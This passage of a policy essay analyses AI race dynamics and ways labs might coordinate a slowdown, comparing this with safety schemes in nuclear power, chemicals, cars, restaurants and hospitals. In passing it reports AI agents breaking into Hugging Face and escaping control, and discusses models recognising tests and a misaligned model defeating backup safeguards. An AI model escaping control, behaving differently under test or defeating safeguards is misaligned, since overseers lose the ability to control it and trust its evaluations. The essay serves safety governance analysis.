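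By July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

Three of the four pointed to their competitors:

- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its precautions would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did.
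- OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone in February 2026. It argued that stopping while less careful developers carried on would not make the world safer.

This reasoning fits Gan's figures, since a lab that pauses alone achieves little and loses a lot. Conditions can also support restraint, as the grim trigger does in a repeated game. But these conditions mostly describe what a lab will do if its rivals are careless, without committing it to anything extra if they are careful, and the lab itself decides whether they are. Labs with such policies can all relax their standards, each citing the others.

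During 2026 several labs began to support slowing down together. In June Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. It said all the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai explains that such a pause would have to cover several countries because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without making AI safer.

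OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Sam Altman then said the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause after an accident is useful, but rivals can't plan around it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

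### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The company moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

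Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's products were delayed by the full six weeks, the company would lose about 8% to 15% of its lead on benchmarks, based on PitchBook's estimate of how fast a lead fades.

The effect on danger is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

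Forecasters have also estimated the effects of stronger measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones | Lifland |
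| Limiting capability research to 15% of computing from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence: a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results are more a check on the calculation than independent evidence. They say the effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

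The 15% limit comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Labs would regularly disclose how they divide their computing, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In the paper's example, a lab cuts capability research from 64% of its computing to 19% and uses more for customers and safety work. This is a common rule much like Gan's. Larsen and Dean expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

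Anthropic's delay could still matter if rivals copy it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei on how other practices have spread. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. That may work when adopting a practice puts a company at little disadvantage, but a lab that copies a training delay gives up part of its position in the race. Anthropic could make copying more attractive by offering to delay longer if its rivals match it.

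### Sharing the winnings

Labs could also agree to make losing the race less painful. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to give away a large share of any extremely high profits. The promise costs them little when they make it, because such profits are unlikely.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. In that model, enmity e measures how bad a rival's success is, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The winner now gives away a share τ of the prize. The teams also rate the causes that receive the money, and e_wc is the enmity they feel towards those causes. If the AI works, the payoffs are:

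- Winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − e_wc)
- Loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_wc)

The donations are worth the same to both, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. The teams then behave as if their enmity were only

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ·e_wc)

If the winner gives away half, with e at 1 and e_wc at 0.2, winning is worth 0.9 instead of 1 and losing is worth 0.4 instead of 0. The teams then behave as if e were 0.56 and take more precautions.

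The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Joining is therefore rational when a team expects to do better with everyone in than with nobody in. The paper's formulas give these results for two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 1 and half the prize given away:

| Enmity between teams | Enmity towards the causes | Risk of disaster without / with the clause | Expected payoff without / with the clause |
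|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 67% / 45% | 0.17 / 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% / 52% | 0.17 / 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 19% / 11% | 0.73 / 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 19% / 13% | 0.73 / 0.61 |

Teams benefit most from joining when the race is most dangerous, because they then have more to gain from avoiding a disaster. In the last row, the race is already fairly safe and the teams don't much like the causes, so they would refuse to join. An early agreement, made while nobody knows who is ahead, can do even better. If e is 1 and e_wc is 0.2, giving away 56% of the prize then makes both teams completely safe.

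The winner might not pay. Bova and colleagues find that teams rarely want to withdraw after they learn who is ahead, but this finding covers only the period before anyone has won. They acknowledge that a company with extreme profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. OpenAI's history gives another reason for doubt. The company originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

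The clause also shares only money, so a lab that races for political power, or to stop a rival it considers reckless, would still lose just as much by coming second. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but their pledge doesn't bind any rival, so it does little to reduce Anthropic's fear of losing.

### What competition law allows

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

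Labs can probably do much of their safety work together under these rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists options including testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and safety methods, and setting standards. The main danger is that the labs could also exchange information about prices or product plans. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an information-sharing agreement.

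A joint pause is riskier because it keeps a product from customers, which a court could treat as an illegal restriction of output. A safety purpose wouldn't automatically make the pause legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

Even a small chance of losing in court can make an agreement not worth joining. In the two-lab example, joint testing costs each lab $0.1 billion. Suppose customers have a 10% chance of proving that the delay cost them $1 billion. The law triples antitrust damages, so the labs would owe $3 billion, or $1.5 billion each, and each lab's expected cost rises from $0.1 billion to $0.25 billion. Companies that notify the government of joint research or standards work can limit the damages to the actual loss, but it isn't clear that an agreement to delay would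 qualify.

On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the parent of xAI). They allege that the public support these companies' leaders gave to a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the essay (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. Companies may slow down independently, and they may jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all.

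People who favour cooperation disagree about whether labs need an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead thinks either new legislation or guidance could help, because uncertainty may deter even legal cooperation.

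Guidance seems enough for testing and incident reports. A limit on speed is different because the labs would be deciding how much competition customers get. The leader might also benefit from slowing everyone down while it is ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and asks whether the industry should police itself. If a government set the limit after hearing from the labs, the labs wouldn't need permission to agree on one among themselves.

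### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest agreement among American labs so far. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of protection, which Gan describes:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are.
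2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. The accord sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audit results and puts no limit on how fast they develop AI.

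Gan therefore expects the accord to make AI somewhat safer without slowing the race. If the audits made safety research more productive, the labs in Gan's model would go faster and lose 26% to 34% of the gain in safety. For example, if productivity rose by a quarter, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed, but only to 66% after they sped up. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That would make the audits compulsory but leave each lab free to choose its speed.

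The model can't show how good the audits will be, and it leaves out one possible benefit of them. A limit on capability research needs someone inside each lab who can check how the lab uses its computing power. If the accord's auditors get that access, they could later enforce a limit like Larsen and Dean's. The companies may agree to audits more readily than to such a limit, so starting with audits is reasonable if the limit follows soon enough.

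### Rivals in other countries

An American speed limit wouldn't bind a Chinese lab. If taxes or insurance make American models more expensive, some customers will switch to foreign ones, including Chinese models that anyone can download. Subsidies for published safety research also help foreign labs, which is an advantage because everyone benefits when foreign models are safer.

The United States has limited time to slow down alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American labs' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a one-year delay could use up the whole lead. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to steal or to learn from by training on their outputs. If so, a domestic limit would reduce the lead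 less than it seems to.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low would take many years of slower development, which probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate.

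Whether a deal could last depends on what each country thinks it would gain by racing alone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. They argue that these payoffs leave out much of the danger of racing, including war and the loss of control over AI.

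Suppose each country that races adds a danger that costs both of them 1.5. The payoffs for one country become:

| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | −1 |

Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In this example, it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will. Trust can therefore be enough, and inspections that increase trust are valuable even without penalties. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 1, the situation is still a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need penalties as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could provoke it into racing.

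Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, but they would also need to find out whether those chips were training a new model or serving customers, without learning enough to steal the model. A limit on chips would also need regular revision, since better methods let a lab do more with the same number of chips.

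Anthropic loosely modeled its idea of a pause on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let each side inspect the other's sites and count the missiles the other destroyed. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. An AI agreement would need inspections at least as intrusive and a way to settle accusations before one side leaves.

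Current international proposals are much less demanding. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory could therefore race ahead without breaking its promises.

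Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to go further with a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. Burnham's office says the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a speed limit, so both could join the compact. It is still only a proposal, and Burnham's outline doesn't include a speed limit.

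## Which safety incentives have lasted for decades in other industries?

The White House Accord and the Paris Call are only weeks old, so nobody knows whether they will last. Schemes that reward safety have lasted more than 25 years in nuclear power, chemicals, cars, restaurants and hospitals. Some made people safer, but at least one has lasted nearly forty years with little evidence that it reduced pollution.

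### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power in general. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check on one another. INPO describes how this works in its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026:

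1. A team that includes engineers from other companies' plants visits each plant about every two years. Among other things, it watches the operators deal with simulated emergencies.
2. The team scores the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the company's chief executive the result in person. The report stays confidential.
3. The reports also go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the plants' owners set up together, and the results affect what each member pays for cover.
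4. If a company won't fix a serious problem, INPO takes it to the chief executive, then to the board, and can finally suspend the company's membership.

INPO's members fund it through dues based on how many plants and reactors they have. Its budget is about $110 million a year, or roughly $1.2 million for each American reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in nearly that much in a day.

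Unlike INPO, the NRC can close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents. Each plant carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every owner owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, so a company with ten could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at somebody else's plant. This gives owners a strong reason to want one another's plants inspected. But this shared coverage comes to only about $15 billion, while the Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion.

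American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. The median plant now produces more than 93% of the power it could. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because every American plant belongs to it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, and the account of INPO's success comes from INPO itself.

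Better evidence exists on whether competition makes nuclear plants less safe. Until the late 1990s, regulators set the price of power from most American plants based on the plants' costs. Utilities then sold or transferred about half of the reactors to companies that sell power at market prices, and critics expected the new owners to neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared these plants with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the change, to separate its effect from nationwide trends. Fires, malfunctions, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold or transferred plants relative to the others. These plants also generated more electricity.

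Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. They sold their output at market prices, so every day of lost output reduced their profit, whereas a utility with cost-based prices could recover much of the cost of a badly run plant from its customers.

The estimates are noisy because such events are rare, and they can't show whether the risk of a meltdown changed. Hausman also thinks the result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and might not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little reason to pay for repairs. A lab that expects the AI race to end in two years is in a similar position. A power plant makes money by running steadily, but even a lab with a longer horizon makes much of its money by releasing the next model before its rivals do.

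### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's equivalent of Three Mile Island came in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered when others were careless.

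The industry's main trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. As King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes but never did, and one of its board members said the approach had no force behind it.

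King and Lenox tested the programme with federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of the worst counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

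Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during those years, so that test was weak. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half across the industry, and non-members' improvement sped up from 1990. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and the public may have put more pressure on companies without the Responsible Care label, which would mean the label protected members from scrutiny.

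Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Two estimates from the same data are 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. That would fit the pattern for ordinary accidents in AI, since an explosion destroys the company's own equipment while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

The association later made outside audits compulsory, with the first due between 2005 and 2007. The audits seem to have made little difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no significant effect on emissions.

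An early draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), suggests a reason. Auditors check that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the programme sets no standard for how ambitious those goals must be. The White House Accord has the same weakness if its auditors only confirm that a lab has internal controls.

The draft also reports that government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Supporters of voluntary standards could see this as a success, because companies were already used to the practices when the law began to require them. The overlap also meant that Responsible Care membership no longer showed much about a company.

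Responsible Care still exists. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), nearly 1,200 of its members' sites undergo outside audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The council doesn't compare its members with non-members.

### Cars: selling safety, then grading it

Carmakers used to say that safety doesn't sell, and their favourite evidence was the 1956 Ford. Ford gave that year's models stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to absorb impact, and offered seat belts as an extra. It spent about a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget on promoting safety. Within months Chevrolet was well ahead in sales, and Ford went back to advertising style and horsepower. The Henry Ford museum's description of one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*,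 repeats the usual verdict that promoting safety did not increase sales.

Ronan (1979) disputes this verdict in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US transport department. One in seven buyers ordered the belts, far more than Ford expected. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year, while Ford had barely changed its own. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars, but that number can't be checked because nobody knows how the same car would have sold without the campaign.

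Buyers who wanted safety also couldn't tell whether they were getting it. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt in 1956, two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including belts that some carmakers sold as options.

Volvo had more success. In 1959 it introduced the three-point belt and let its competitors use the design. Arbel presents this as a successful bet, because Volvo became one of the world's best-known car brands. But Volvo sells only about 1% of the world's cars, so its reputation for safety supported a profitable niche without making the rest of the industry follow. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, but most drivers didn't wear them until states began requiring it in the 1980s.

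Crash ratings let buyers tell safe cars from unsafe ones. The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, added tougher tests in 1995. Euro NCAP began in 1997 with support from European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. Carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars under its first rules, but a Volvo did so within months, and by 2001 a Renault had earned five.

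Carmakers pay for redesigns in return for a safety rating that buyers can understand. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, at 64 km/h. Within about two years, thirteen carmakers had redesigned models to do better, according to *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014). They strengthened the passenger compartment, added energy-absorbing structures, or shaped the front so that the car slides off the barrier. The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016) reports that carmakers redesigned 97 vehicles, and that almost three-quarters of them then earned the top rating.

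Some carmakers improved only the driver's side, which was the side IIHS tested. IIHS then crashed seven top-rated small SUVs on the passenger's side (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). Only one did well enough for the same rating, and at least one was rated poor. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers had died in frontal crashes in 2014. IIHS responded by adding a passenger-side test (IIHS, 2017).

Even so, ratings have probably saved many lives. The institute's researchers have estimated that drivers of top-rated cars in an earlier frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of the worst-rated cars. Careful people may choose safer cars, which would exaggerate the difference, but the physical reasons are well understood. A car built to do well in a crash test is usually stronger in similar crashes on the road.

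Safety incentives based on test results fail when a product behaves differently during a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an emissions test and turn on the full pollution controls. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

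### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their latest hygiene inspection grade on a card in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and customers began to take hygiene into account. By comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, they also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. The study became standard evidence for public grades.

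*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) challenged the estimate. It used better hospital data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the cards arrived. Illness would therefore have fallen anyway, and it fell just as much in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. This removes the best evidence that hygiene grades prevent illness, though it doesn't prove that they are useless. A safety grade for AI could also get undeserved credit if it began just after a bad year.

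Grades can also become uninformative while the scheme survives. In an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that almost every restaurant in San Diego got an A.

Hospital report cards show how a grade can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjustment is imperfect because surgeons can see risks that aren't in the official data. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere. It found that the report cards led surgeons to operate on healthier patients, while sicker patients had worse outcomes and cost more to treat. The report cards also helped match difficult cases with better hospitals, but the harm outweighed this benefit over the few years studied.

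A hypothetical example shows why a surgeon might be tempted to refuse the sickest patients. Of 100 patients, 90 have a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 10 have a 20% risk that the official data don't capture. If the surgeon operates on all of them, 2.9 die on average. Refusing the ten sickest lowers the surgeon's published death rate from 2.9% to 1%. But if those ten have a 30% risk of dying without surgery, average deaths among the 100 rise from 2.9 to 3.9.

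A lab graded on incidents among customers could do something similar by keeping its riskiest model for internal use. This could improve its record, but the model might still escape, as OpenAI's test agents did.

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Four conditions recur in these schemes, although none of the public ratings needed all of them.

| | Frequent, measurable failures | Sanction behind the rating | One firm's accident hurts the others | Who funds the body |
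|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear peer review | Unplanned shutdowns, equipment faults | Higher premiums, closure by the NRC | Yes | Members' dues |
| Responsible Care | Emissions, leaks | Expulsion, apparently never used | Yes | Members' dues |
| Crash ratings | Road deaths and injuries | Lost sales | Hardly | Insurers, governments, motoring clubs |
| Restaurant grades | Failed inspections | Lost customers, closure | Hardly | Local government |
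| Surgeons' report cards | Deaths after surgery | Lost reputation | Hardly | State government |
| Frontier AI | Many for ordinary accidents | Small fines in US states, larger ones and sales limits in Europe | Unclear | No inspection body yet |

AI has many measurable failures, but outsiders see only some of them. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. Nuclear plants send INPO monthly data, including equipment failure details, and INPO passes some of it to the NRC. INPO shares the lessons with all its members but keeps each plant's evaluation private, because staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could use their words against the company. Labs could adopt a similar arrangement quickly, but the public would still need another way to judge them.

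The United States mostly lacks a credible sanction against AI labs. King and Lenox argue that INPO worked partly because the NRC was what the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". No American agency has a comparable power to stop a lab from training a model. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, but a lab could still train and use it elsewhere.

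It is less clear whether labs would suffer for one another's accidents. Trout expects they would. But Claude gained users when people left ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract, and investors still rushed to buy Anthropic's shares four months after the Hugging Face attack. A larger accident might make the public afraid of every lab, but a rule that depends on this fear would be weakest before the accident.

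Nuclear companies also had less reason to hide things from each other, because most were local monopolies when they founded INPO and didn't compete for customers. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months, and visiting engineers see how other companies run their plants. A frontier lab would worry that inspectors on loan from its competitors might take its training methods home. INPO survived when electricity companies began to compete, but it was twenty years old by then, and these companies have few secrets worth stealing because they all sell the same product.

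Funding is the easiest condition to meet. A budget like INPO's would cost OpenAI and Anthropic about 0.1% of their combined revenue. INPO has around 375 staff, including those on loan, to oversee 22 member companies, while the EU's AI evaluation unit started enforcement with 36 people. Salaries in AI are much higher, but even ten times INPO's budget would be affordable. Independence is harder, because INPO's board consists mainly of chief executives from the companies it inspects.

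In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later added that effective schemes need a forum where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change, as well as outside pressure and impartial checks. The White House Accord gives its signatories such a forum, but not yet the outside pressure.

### Faster change and fewer warnings

These comparisons may be misleading because the other industries had time to learn. INPO visits a plant every two years and a reactor can run for sixty, but an AI lab might release half a dozen models in two years. IIHS took five years to extend its tests from the driver's side to the passenger's, and Responsible Care went more than fifteen years without compulsory audits. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a scheme that takes five years to correct its first mistake will be too late.

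The other industries also learned from disasters that left most people alive to demand changes. Engineers learned where cars were weak from tens of thousands of road deaths a year. Three Mile Island ruined a reactor without killing anyone at the time, and even after Bhopal, other chemical companies and governments were able to respond. An AI that escaped human control might do its worst damage the first time. In that case, grading labs on ordinary accidents would reward the wrong precautions, and a lab with an excellent record could still cause a catastrophe.

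Even the nuclear industry's long record is weak evidence about disasters this rare. If American reactors had a meltdown once every 50 years on average, there would still be about a 39% chance of none in the 47 years since Three Mile Island. Peer review also missed the danger at Fukushima. The plant's owner belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which extended INPO's kind of inspection to other countries after Chernobyl. The association's reviews concentrated on how well people ran their plants, but Fukushima failed because a tsunami was higher than the plant's defences.

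Nuclear engineers can learn about disasters that haven't happened. When something goes wrong at an American plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how close it came to damaging the reactor's core. For example, if a fault leaves only two safeguards, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of core damage is 1 in 10,000. Regulators can rank faults this way and deal with the worst first, even if none of them hurt anyone.

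AI labs could try the same with escapes and near misses, but for the calculation they would need to know how the remaining safeguards would fail. Unlike a pump, a misaligned model may try to defeat the backup, and if it is clever enough to get past one safeguard, it may be clever enough to get past the next. If the second safeguard fails in half of the cases where the first does, the chance in the example rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200.

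Still, some borrowed ideas may work despite the speed of AI. The nuclear industry founded INPO in about nine months, and the AI companies signed the White House Accord about two months after the Hugging Face attack. Sharing near misses, paying inspectors from a common fund and giving a regulator the power to stop dangerous work don't require decades of accident data. Grades and premiums can't reflect the risk of catastrophe without such data, which labs may not have in time.
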